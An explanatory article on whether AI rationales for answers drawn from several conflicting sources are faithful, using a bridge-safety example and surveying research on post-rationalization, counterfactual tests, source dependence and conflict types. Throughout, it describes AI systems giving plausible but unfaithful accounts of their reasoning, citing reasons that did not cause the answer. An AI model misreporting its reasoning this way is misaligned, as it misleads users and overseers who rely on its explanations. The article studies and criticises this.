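# Faithful rationales for AI answers that draw on several sources

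## What a rationale claims and what makes it faithful

An AI system that answers a question from several sources often adds a rationale, which is an account of why it reached its answer, including the sources it names. A source is any separate piece of information the system receives, whether a document, a data series or the output of another program. Readers rely on rationales most when the sources disagree, because they can't see from the answer alone which source prevailed or why. A rationale can convince readers and agree with every source it cites, yet still misdescribe how the system reached its answer. Distinguishing such a rationale from an accurate one requires defined terms and several kinds of test.

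### A bridge and four sources

Suppose a city engineer asks a system whether a closed bridge can reopen. The system receives four sources. A is a report in which an inspector declares the bridge fit for traffic. B is a log from strain sensors on the deck, with readings above the permitted limit, which counts against reopening. C and D are news stories whose writers repeat the inspector's conclusion. The system answers "safe to reopen" and adds:

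> The inspector's report (A) found no structural damage, and two news stories (C and D) confirm this. The sensor log (B) shows strain above the limit, but sensors of this type tend to drift after long use, so the inspection deserves more weight. The bridge is therefore safe to reopen.

The paragraph is short, but it makes four claims, and a reader would have to check each in a different way.

1. What each source contains. Anyone with the four texts can check this by reading them.
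2. Which sources the system used. The rationale presents A, C and D as grounds for the answer, and B as something that the system considered and set aside. No amount of reading in the four texts will settle this, because it is a claim about the system.
3. How the system settled the conflict. The stated reason is sensor drift. Drift may or may not be a good reason to discount B, and it may or may not be the reason why the system discounted B.
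4. Why the answer follows. An engineer might grant everything about A and B and still object that an absence of visible damage does not make a bridge safe under load.

The word "confirm" is also misleading, because the journalists took their conclusion from the inspector, so C and D add almost nothing to A. Source dependence is the degree to which sources share an origin. The greater it is, the less their agreement adds as evidence. Counted separately, three sources favor reopening and one opposes it, but it is better to count A, C and D as one source, which leaves one on each side.

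### How a language model answers from documents

Most systems of this kind rely on retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents for a question and having a language model answer from them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, describe the two stages. In the retrieval stage the system finds documents whose meaning is close to the question. In the generation stage it joins those documents to the question in one long prompt, and the model writes the answer a token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

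$$P(a \mid Q, C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, Q, C; \theta)$$

Here Q is the question, C the retrieved documents, a_t the token at position t, and a_{<t} the tokens written before it. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers fixed by training. They store its parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without reading any supplied source.

Both the documents and the model's parameters influence every token, and the finished sentence doesn't show how much each contributed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory, and concludes that one has to look inside the model to tell which it used.

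In the bridge rationale, the remark about drifting sensors appears in none of the four sources. If it is true, it came from parametric knowledge, which is acceptable because a model needs background knowledge to read a strain log. But the same parameters might also hold outdated information that the bridge was in good repair, and the answer might rest on that. Zhang and colleagues found such cases when they gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned. In an ordinary retrieval system, errors in which the model relied on its memory and ignored the passage stood at 13.6% on one set of questions and 16.4% on another.

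The formula also shows why it matters whether the model writes its reasons before or after its answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm first writes that the third side is √169 = 13 cm, then adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so these steps can influence the answer. Reasons that the model writes after the answer cannot influence it, though they may still describe correctly how the model reached it.

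A self-explanation is a rationale written by the same model that gave the answer. One kind is a chain of thought that the system offers as its reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) lists two others. The model may pick out the words in the input that mattered most (in the bridge case, perhaps "no structural damage") or state what would have changed its answer ("had the inspector found cracks, the answer would have been no").

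All of these explanations are themselves model output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that they amount to introspection, because the model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no separate access to facts about that process. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, in which case the explanation comes from a different run than the one the user wanted explained.

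### Plausible, supported, faithful

A rationale is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. A claim is supported if the cited source states or implies it, whether or not the system used that source. Each of these three properties can hold without the other two.

Suppose the rationale added that the inspector had driven two loaded lorries across the bridge. Report A mentions no such trial, and the answer was not based on one. The sentence would still reassure a reader who never opens the report, so it is plausible but nothing more. Now suppose the whole rationale were "The bridge has two lanes (D)". Story D contains that fact, so the claim is supported, but it persuades nobody and played no part in producing the answer.

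A rationale can be faithful without being supported by the sources or believable to a reader. Suppose the system misread the units in log B, took the strain to be within the limit, and so found no conflict among the sources. The rationale "A, C and D report no damage, and B shows strain within the limit" would then accurately describe what produced the answer. But its statement about B is unsupported, and an engineer who has seen the log will not believe it.

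The rationale in the example is harder to judge than any of these, because the system could have produced the same words in several ways. It may really have discounted the log because of drift. It may have chosen whatever most of the texts repeated, with drift playing no part. Or it may have had the answer from memory before the documents made any difference, and then found reasons for it. Attaching reasons or citations to an answer already chosen is called post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the question of Germany's capital. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so gives the same output whether it took the fact from the document or already had it in memory.

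Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness its present form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how researchers evaluate explanations. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They did not invent the terms, and they trace "faithful" in this sense to a 1985 work. They objected that researchers kept conflating the two, often without naming which one they had measured. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

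Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also concluded that evaluators should not compare a model's explanation with a correct human one, because wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones, and the human explanation only shows what the system ought to have done.

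They also rejected better user performance as evidence of faithfulness, using a hypothetical system as a counterexample. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon perform better with these highlights, even though the highlights misreport what the system relied on. By the same reasoning, a panel of engineers' approval of the bridge rationale shows only that it is plausible.

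Agarwal and colleagues applied the two terms to large language models. They argue that training makes these models tend towards plausibility. The models first learn from text that people wrote, and further training then rewards the responses that human raters prefer, which in practice are coherent ones. Neither step rewards an accurate account of the model's own workings. The argument is based on how training works and isn't backed by measurement, but it gives a reason to expect self-explanations to read well whether or not they are accurate.

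Agarwal and colleagues also use hypothetical examples. In one, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, while the prediction really depends on the weekday of the appointment. A physician who finds the explanation medically sensible has no reason to look further, and the engineer at the bridge is in the same position. In the other example, a student asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, and an explanation reporting that would be faithful but useless to the student, who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether faithfulness or plausibility matters more should depend on how the explanation will be used.

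### "Faithful to the context"

In work on retrieval, "faithful" usually has another meaning, which is that the retrieved text supports the answer. *Ragas* (2023), a widely used set of automatic measures, calls an answer faithful to the context if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved text. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the text. Zhang and colleagues similarly call an answer faithful if it neither contradicts the retrieved passages nor leaves out crucial details. A high score for the bridge answer would mean that A, C and D contain what the system attributes to them, but the score would be the same if the system had answered from memory.

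*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how much the meanings of "faithful" can differ. The study scored several retrieval methods with a tool that counts an answer as faithful when none of its claims contradict the supplied text. The methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902. A version of the system that received no text, and so could not have used a source, got the highest score, 0.978, because there was nothing for it to contradict. The study rightly treats that figure as an artefact of measurement.

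### A faithful account of bad reasoning

Suppose the system did settle the bridge question by counting sources, and wrote, "Three of the four sources favour reopening, so the bridge is safe to reopen." This rationale is faithful, and it describes each source accurately, but the reasoning is poor because C and D merely repeat A. Because the rationale is faithful, the engineer can see the mistake and reject the answer. If the system had relied on the same count but written a paragraph about sensor drift instead, the rationale would have hidden the mistake.

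Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can give a wrong answer together with an explanation that faithfully reflects how it went wrong. Barez and colleagues are less consistent on this point. They list soundness, meaning correct reasoning by the standards of logic or law, among four properties of a faithful chain of thought. They say it is not strictly required, because the model itself can reason badly, but later call the four properties jointly necessary. The first statement is the better guide, because if only sound rationales could be faithful, no system could faithfully explain an error in its own reasoning.

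### A claim about causes

"So", "therefore" and "because" are causal words when a system uses them about its own answer. Here they mean that A and the thought about drift led to the answer. If that is true, then had those been different, the system should have given a different answer or reached the same one by another route. Reading the rationale is therefore not enough to establish that it is faithful. Someone has to change A or the thought about drift and check whether the answer, or the route to it, changes.

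Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This definition makes support part of faithfulness. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because a source can cause an answer without supporting it, as the misread sensor log did.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests the causal condition with a counterfactual edit, which changes one fact in the input to see whether the answer and the rationale change accordingly. The experimenters find a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages (titles included) with a false one, and run the model again. If the model now gives the false value, it was reading the passages, and if it still gives the original, it was answering from memory. The experimenters discard runs that give both values or neither. They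 also leave out questions that contain the value, since they cannot edit the question.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states the causal requirement as a rule that an explanation should mention an added factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. If deleting the news stories would have flipped the bridge answer, a rationale that never mentions them is unfaithful. If deleting them would have changed nothing, "two news stories confirm this" is unfaithful too, because it presents the stories as grounds for the answer when they had no effect on it.

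An answer's agreement with its stated reasons is also weak evidence that the model relied on them. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) separates agreement from reliance in tasks where the model first fills in an intermediate structure, from which a fixed rule yields a decision. The model's own decision may match the rule's result because the model used the structure, or because it reached the same decision through a shortcut from the input. To find out which, the experimenters alter the structure and check whether the model's decision changes as the rule requires. In the bridge example, one could apply this test by rewriting the reasoning so that the log outweighs the inspection, then checking whether the system still reopens the bridge.

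That experiment only makes sense for reasons written before the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" faithfulness, where the explanation reflects the decision process, from "causal" faithfulness, where the answer must also depend on the written reasoning. The definition above describes explanatory faithfulness. A system can achieve this by making its answer depend on its stated reasons, but a rationale written afterwards may also be faithful if it correctly identifies what caused the answer.

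### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

No readable rationale could list everything that happens in a model with billions of parameters. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and must lose information, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. If one such input made a method unfaithful, every method would be unfaithful and the term would no longer be useful. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose.

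Barez and colleagues similarly hold that a chain of thought should identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combined, but need not report every internal computation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer and how much the model's explanations imply that it does, and defines faithfulness as the alignment between the two sets of scores. A rationale that describes the inspection's effect correctly but omits a small effect of the headline in C would score fairly well on such a measure, while one that attributes the answer entirely to sensor drift, when drift had no effect, would score badly.

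Researchers disagree about how to treat omissions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many rationales that researchers count as unfaithful are merely incomplete, since a short text cannot name every influence. This is a fair defence of leaving out minor influences, but a weak one if the rationale leaves out what decided the answer. For example, if the system reopened the bridge because of the inspector's report, a rationale that never mentioned the report would leave out the deciding influence.

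### Why no single test suffices

Each available test has a blind spot, and the bridge example shows several of them. Ablation means removing a source or component and recording how the answer changes. If the inspector's report is removed, the answer may well stay the same because C and D still carry its conclusion, but this doesn't show that the report had no influence. Source attribution scores how much each source changed the answer, measured from outside the rationale. It has the same problem when it relies on removing sources one at a time. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified the underlying assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, and this assumption fails when sources copy each other.

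Counterfactual edits can also mislead. If the experimenter changes "no structural damage" to "a cracked bearing" in A only, the edit creates a new conflict between the inspector's report and the news. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can also change their answers because of a missing comma, or from one run to the next on the same input, and that unnatural edited text may cause a refusal. A changed answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the experimenter also knows how often the answer changes without a substantive reason.

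Simulatability avoids some of these problems by measuring how well a rationale helps an observer predict the system's answers to altered inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the observer must be a human or a language model acting as a judge. Results on this measure are more favorable to self-explanations than much of the literature. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations carried useful predictive information for every model evaluated. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* acknowledges that a rationale may help with prediction and still omit a decisive cue.

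Researchers who agree on an experiment may still disagree on how to score it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged a hint in the prompt in 10,276 cases where the hint had moved a model to a wrong answer. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. The same search backed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and a separate model, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. One of the twelve models tested ranked first under the panel and seventh under the separate judge. Much of the gap arises because a chain of thought may mention a hint, such as a professor's suggestion of option C, without presenting it as a reason for choosing C.

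Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the metrics themselves. They edited the facts encoded in models so that two versions of a model gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both versions should answer no, one because it was edited to identify her as a researcher and the other because it was edited to identify her as a lawyer. Each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other version, so a good metric should score a version's own explanation higher than the other's.

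None of the seven metrics tested beat chance reliably across two models and four tasks. The most consistent one, which rewords the chain of thought and checks that the answer doesn't change, beat chance in five of eight comparisons. These results are tentative because the models were small, the alterations worked poorly in one of the tasks, and a tie counted as a failure, which heavily penalizes metrics that can only return yes or no. Graded versions of the same metrics did much better. Still, a pass on any one of these metrics is weak evidence of faithfulness.

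It is also easier to show that a rationale is unfaithful than to show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that one well-chosen counterexample is enough to show a method can produce unfaithful rationales, whereas proving faithfulness would require a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Wallat and colleagues therefore call for a set of necessary conditions, each with its own test. Changing the relevant passage in a cited document should change the statement or how the system reached it, and adding an irrelevant document should leave the citation unchanged. Passing many such tests justifies some trust in a rationale.

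The first step is therefore to weigh the sources, because a rationale can hardly explain a conflict that nobody noticed, or discount three agreeing sources that all derive from one. The next step is to produce the rationale, and choices at this stage determine whether the stated reasons can affect the answer at all. The last step is to test the citations, the written reasoning and how well the rationale matches the model's internals, since a rationale can pass one of these tests and fail another.

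## Sorting and weighing sources before explaining the answer

A careful reader of conflicting sources first decides which ones are relevant, since an irrelevant source can neither support nor contradict an answer. The reader then works out what kind of disagreement remains, how reliable and recent each source is, and which sources share an origin. The reader can answer outright, qualify the answer or decline to give one only after these steps. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, train models to write down several of these decisions before answering, starting with a verdict on each document.

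A rationale can report such decisions only if the system made them. The bridge rationale includes a judgment about reliability (the sensors tend to drift), but leaves out dates and the kind of disagreement.

### Relevance

A document can concern the right subject and still not answer the question. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for the date the Titanic set sail. One result gives 11 April 1912, when the ship anchored at Queenstown, and the others give 10 April or just April. The results don't conflict, because the first one answers a different question.

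Short extracts make this kind of mistake more likely. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the search engine's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. Only the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history, such as its first car releases. A system that had read only the snippets would have wrongly explained the dates as a disagreement between sources.

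Many sources answer only part of a question, so Mishra and colleagues include "partially supports" among their verdicts. They argue that models limited to "useful" and "useless" refuse to answer whenever no single document is decisive. A and B both deserve the middle verdict because an inspector looks for damage and a sensor measures strain, and neither observation alone proves that the bridge can carry traffic. The rationale should state what each source establishes and name any source that the system set aside as irrelevant.

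### Five kinds of conflict

Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. They distinguish five types of cases, including one in which the sources don't conflict.

| Type | How the answers in the sources relate | Example question | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | They are equivalent, perhaps with more or less detail | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without raising doubts |
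| Complementary information | They differ, but one person could accept them all | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | They are incompatible, and each source argues for a side | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarize each side neutrally |
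| Outdated information | They are incompatible because some are older | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest information; mentioning older figures is optional |
| Misinformation | They are incompatible, and at least one is probably false, misleading or inaccurate | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones |

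The bridge case could belong to several of these types, depending on facts that the rationale leaves out. If the inspector visited on 3 March and the log runs to 10 March, the report may be outdated and the system should rely on the log. If someone can show that the sensors have drifted, the log is inaccurate and the system should disregard it. If neither is true, the two measurements conflict and the answer should present both.

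A and B might not conflict at all. A bridge can be overstressed without visible cracks, so an engineer could accept both that the inspector saw no damage and that the strain exceeded the limit. The findings would then be complementary, even though people draw opposite conclusions from them (reopen the bridge or keep it closed). A rationale should therefore name the kind of disagreement and the fact that identifies it, such as the two dates.

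Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators labelled each question independently and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. Five models from 2024 and 2025 correctly identified the type of conflict in 53.1% to 65.3% of cases.

The experimenters also checked whether the models' answers handled each type of disagreement in the required way. With an ordinary prompt, between 59.4% and 68.3% did. Yet in the same runs, the sources supported more than 90% of the factual sentences in the answers. An answer can therefore misrepresent a disagreement even when its individual sentences are well supported, for instance by presenting only one side of a live debate.

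Adherence rose by 24 points on average when the experimenters supplied the correct type, and by 9 points when a model first had to predict the type itself. Much of the difficulty is therefore in recognizing the type, since the models could usually write the appropriate answer once they had it. The effect was largest for conflicting opinions, where a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 36.2% to 73.3% after predicting the type. On questions without a conflict, predicting the type lowered its score slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%.

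These figures come from an automatic judge, which agreed with human raters on 89% of a sample. The models are no longer current, and the set contains only five cases of misinformation, too few to show how models handle it.

### Reliability and date

Newer sources aren't always better. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding when new evidence should overturn an existing conclusion in medicine. The same language model answers each question three times, once from its parametric knowledge, once from a fixed collection of PubMed records, textbooks and Wikipedia articles, and once from a web search. Because the model writes these candidate answers separately, any disagreement between them is easy to see.

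The model then labels each web page as high, medium or low quality based on its authority, recency and type of content. In the verifier step, it reads all the candidate answers and evidence and chooses one of five options: accept a consensus, keep the answer from memory, keep the answer from the collection, accept the web answer, or ask for another search.

Two further checks protect against opposite mistakes. One, the override guard, applies when the verifier has chosen a web answer that conflicts with the others. If no web page is high quality, the system rejects the web answer. Otherwise it searches again, targeting the disagreement. It accepts the web answer only if the new evidence fits the question, supports that answer over the earlier one and leaves no material conflict unresolved.

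The challenge audit covers the reverse case, in which memory and the collection agree, the web answer differs, and the verifier has not accepted it. The earlier consensus may be outdated. The system again searches for evidence on the disputed point, and considers the challenge only if it finds at least one high-quality source or two of medium quality. Even then, the system keeps the consensus unless the evidence clearly supports the web answer.

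This lets a rationale specify which answer was the default, which source challenged it, how the system rated that source, and why the challenge succeeded or failed. "The inspection deserves more weight" includes none of this information. It would be better to give the date of the last sensor calibration, or to note that none of the sources mentions one.

The results depend heavily on how well the model answers without retrieval. On 655 questions from specialist medical examinations, the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B scored 66.87% with the best conventional method and 73.74% with CLEAR. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84.12% without retrieval and only 85.04% with CLEAR. On HealthBench, which scores replies in realistic health conversations against physicians' criteria, o3-mini's score fell from 0.3334 to 0.2422. Wang and colleagues think the retrieved material interfered with answers that were already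 good.

The largest gain with o3-mini was from 71.30 to 82.38 on a set of patient cases, but the web search found the published report behind the case for 60.4% of the diagnosis questions and 75.0% of the treatment questions. A doctor with a new patient would have no such report to find. Wang and colleagues found no copies of the questions themselves, and they regard finding the original report as normal for a good search.

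In one experiment, the system ran 123 follow-up searches and revised 12 answers, and overall accuracy rose from 77.22% to 78.13%. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the guard and the audit each contribute.

CLEAR also takes agreement between memory and the collection as its default, which may be a mistake. A model has probably seen much of PubMed and Wikipedia in training, so its memory and the collection may draw on the same texts. Their agreement would then be only slightly stronger evidence than either answer alone.

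### Shared origins

The bridge case shows how much a shared origin can matter. Suppose that, before anyone reads the sources, the bridge is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that each source is right 80% of the time whichever is true. Such a source is four times as likely to report "safe" when the bridge is safe as when it is not (0.8/0.2). Each independent report of "safe" therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 4, and each report of "unsafe" divides them by 4. Treating A, C and D as independent gives

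$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = 1 \times \underbrace{4 \times 4 \times 4}_{A,\,C,\,D} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}}_{B} = 16$$

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. But the journalists copied the inspector and would have printed the same conclusion whether he was right or wrong. Given A, their stories leave the odds unchanged:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = 1 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$$

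The probability is now 50%, which is where it stood before anyone read anything.

Sensor drift matters less than the copying. If drift leaves the sensors right only 60% of the time, log B divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, and the probability of safety rises from 50% to 73%. Counting the copies as separate evidence raises it from 50% to 94%. The original rationale discusses the drift but obscures the copying by using the word "confirm".

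Many sources fall somewhere between a copy and an independent witness. Suppose the journalists had visited the bridge themselves but relied on the inspector's measurements. Their errors would then overlap with his without matching them exactly. For numerical estimates a simple formula covers this, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. It assumes k sources whose errors follow a normal distribution, with the same variance σ² for each source and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The average of their estimates then has variance σ²[1 + (k−1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n, so the k sources are worth

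$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three sources are worth 3 when ρ is 0, 1.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when ρ is 1. There is also a ceiling, because n never exceeds 1/ρ however many sources one adds. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

The formula's assumptions limit how far one can rely on it. Sources seldom have equal error variances, ρ is usually unknown, and the error in a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is not normally distributed. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports count as 1.702 independent ones, compared with 1.875 under the formula. At 0.6, the values are 1.274 and 1.364. For the bridge, with 80% reliability and a correlation of 0.5 among A, C and D, their equations give about 1.33 independent reports and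 a 61% chance that the bridge is safe, whereas the formula's value of 1.5 would give 67%.

Such precision is rarely available in practice, but a rationale can still state which sources share an origin, the evidence for this (such as an attribution or identical wording), and whether the later sources contain anything new.

### When counting each source once makes the estimate worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once, which is correct for pure copies such as C and D. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on reports that share a source but still carry some evidence of their own.

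They generated 2,976 artificial cases, called worlds. In each world a hidden fact is either true or false, with a prior probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Two sources provide three reports each, and every report is right 65% of the time. The correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, with 744 worlds at each level. The prompt included all these numbers and the source of each report. The experimenters could therefore calculate the exact posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would give.

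Four models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) answered every world both with a plain prompt and with an instruction to use only each source's earliest original report and "count it once". The error was the squared distance between the model's probability and the exact posterior, averaged over the worlds.

At a correlation of zero, the three reports from a source share a label but err independently, so all six count as separate evidence. In a world with a prior of 0.5 where all six reports agree, each multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and together they raise the probability to 98%. Following the instruction means discarding four of these good reports because of their labels, and the remaining two raise the probability only to 78%.

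Opus and Sol both followed the instruction, answering within 0.001 of what the rule prescribes in all 744 such worlds. Under the plain prompt, their answers were within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 743 and 744 worlds respectively, so following the instruction raised their error from almost zero to 0.044. The instruction did not increase their error at a correlation of 1, where later reports add nothing.

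The rule helped Haiku in some worlds. With the plain prompt, Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight, counting three perfectly correlated reports as about 2.9 independent ones. The instruction lowered its error by 0.030 at a correlation of 1 and raised it by about the same amount at a correlation of zero. Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 uncorrelated worlds, yet its error fell by 0.014. Its answers to the plain prompt had stayed too close to the prior, and the instruction brought them somewhat nearer the exact posterior.

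Following a weighting rule is therefore poor evidence that a system weighted its sources well. In the uncorrelated worlds, Opus could have written "I counted each source once", and that rationale would have faithfully described a method that made its estimate worse. A reader also needs to know why the system applied the rule. In the bridge case, the reason would be that C and D contain nothing beyond A.

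Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, telling the models that a copy adds nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. The note never raised the error by more than 0.0002 for any of the four models at any of the four correlations. The stricter rule still helped Haiku more when the correlation was high.

Real documents don't come with stated reliabilities and correlations. In an exploratory follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld some of the parameters and described the dependence only in words. Opus and Sol then came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 319 and 435 of 998 worlds, compared with all 998 when they were given every parameter. Some decline was inevitable, because the exact posterior depends on numbers the models weren't given. The comparisons between models are descriptive, since the two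 preregistered tests concerned other quantities.

### Reporting each source's verdict

A system can also show readers the disagreement directly by giving the verdict that each source's evidence would lead to. Biswas and Uzuner (2026) do this for fact-checking in *Contradiction to Consensus*. Their system has a language model negate a claim, then searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both versions so that the search does not favor supporting evidence. It merges the best sentences, and a language model gives a verdict on the claim. For each source, the system also records the log-probability the model assigned to its verdict, as a measure of confidence.

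Searching for a claim's negation usually raised accuracy, typically by 2% to 10% in relative terms. But the search may not have found opposing evidence, because some of the negations don't contradict the claim. For example, the model negated "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" as "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", and both can be true. Some of the benefit may come from searching with a second wording.

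Merging the sources had mixed results. On Averitec, a set of contested social and political claims, merged evidence gave higher accuracy than Google alone for four of the five models. It did so for two models on health claims and for none on LIAR, which consists of political claims. The largest model's accuracy on LIAR fell from 41.5% to 32.0%. The extra sources were Wikipedia and PubMed, a biomedical archive that contains little relevant to a politician's speech. Reporting the evidence by source would let a reader notice this mismatch.

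The models were most confident when all three sources led to the same verdict and least confident when all three differed. Biswas and Uzuner also treat a small spread in confidence across sources as a sign of agreement. This is unsafe, because a model could judge a claim true on PubMed's evidence and false on Google's with equal confidence, and the spread would be zero. Readers need the verdict for each source as well as the confidence. Confidence also varies between models, so raw values from different models aren't comparable without calibration. The system does not consider dates or grade the reliability of sources. Biswas and Uzuner leave both for future work.

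For the bridge, a report of this kind would list it as safe according to A, unsafe according to B, and safe according to C and D. This makes the conflict obvious, but unless the report also notes where C and D came from, readers may count three sources against one.

### Answering, qualifying or abstaining

The system's answer should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probabilities. If opening an unsafe bridge is L times as bad as keeping a safe one closed, opening a bridge makes sense only when the probability that it is safe exceeds L/(L+1). If L is 99, the threshold is 99%. Both the inflated estimate of 94% and the corrected estimate of 50% fall below it.

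Refusing to answer whenever sources disagree is no solution either. Mishra and colleagues point out that disagreement often leaves room for a narrower answer. Here the system can report what the inspector and the sensors found, decline to call the bridge safe, and name the evidence that would settle the matter. With the dates supposed earlier, its rationale might read:

> The inspector (A, 3 March) found no structural damage and declared the bridge fit for traffic. The news stories (C and D) repeat his conclusion and add no evidence. The sensor log (B, up to 10 March) shows strain above the limit. Both findings may be correct, because a bridge can be overstressed without visible damage. Sensors of this type can drift (general knowledge, not from the sources), but no source shows that these have. The evidence does not establish that the bridge is safe, so the bridge should stay closed until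 an engineer has checked the sensors and assessed the strain.

An engineer can check most of this against the four texts, and the rationale marks the one remark that comes from parametric knowledge. But a model could write the same paragraph after reaching its answer another way, such as by habitually favoring one kind of source.

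## How language models actually settle conflicts between sources

An experimenter can test whether a model habitually favors one kind of source by changing one feature of a conflict, such as which source comes last or whose name is on it, and keeping the rest fixed. If the answer changes, that feature influenced it, and a rationale that credits something else is incomplete at best. Such experiments have found influences that no engineer would accept as reasons. The newest models tested this way are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, which are older than the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so particular preferences may have changed since.

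### Text against numbers

In the bridge case, an inspector's written account conflicts with sensor readings. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) built an artificial benchmark for such conflicts in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. Each item starts from a simulated risk level between 0 and 1, which drifts from minute to minute with some random noise. The model has to predict whether the next value will be above or below 0.5. It may receive 16 readings, or a written summary that describes the level and trend without giving any values. To create a conflict, the experimenters write the summary from a second simulated series that leads to the opposite answer.

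| Setting | How the two sources differ | Which source is right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One is text and the other numbers; they cover the same period | Text in some items, numbers in others |
| Recency | They cover different periods, with times shown | The newer one |
| Reliability | One has half its readings missing, or a note about corrupted data | The undamaged one |
| Tool forecast | One describes past observations; the other is a forecasting tool's prediction from those same observations | The observations |

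In one recency item, a patient's readings climb from 0.74 to 0.96 between 14:02 and 14:09. A later summary, covering 14:26 to 14:33, lists the risk as low. The question is about 14:34, so the model should follow the summary.

Carletti and colleagues tested seven open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. All scored very high when given only the correct source. In baseline conflicts, the Qwen3 models followed the numbers, Llama and Mistral tended to favour the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Some of the larger Qwen3 models scored below 50% when the text was right. Baseline prompts don't indicate which source is right, so a low score reflects a preference rather than a mistake. The preference still decided the answer, so a faithful rationale would have to include the fact that the model chose the log because it was numerical.

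Nearly every model also gave more weight to whichever source came last, especially if that source was text. Models followed dates more consistently than warnings about missing or corrupted data. Tool forecasts reduced accuracy the most. When the observations came before the forecast, the accuracy of Qwen3 and Gemma often fell close to zero. The forecasts influenced Llama and Mistral less.

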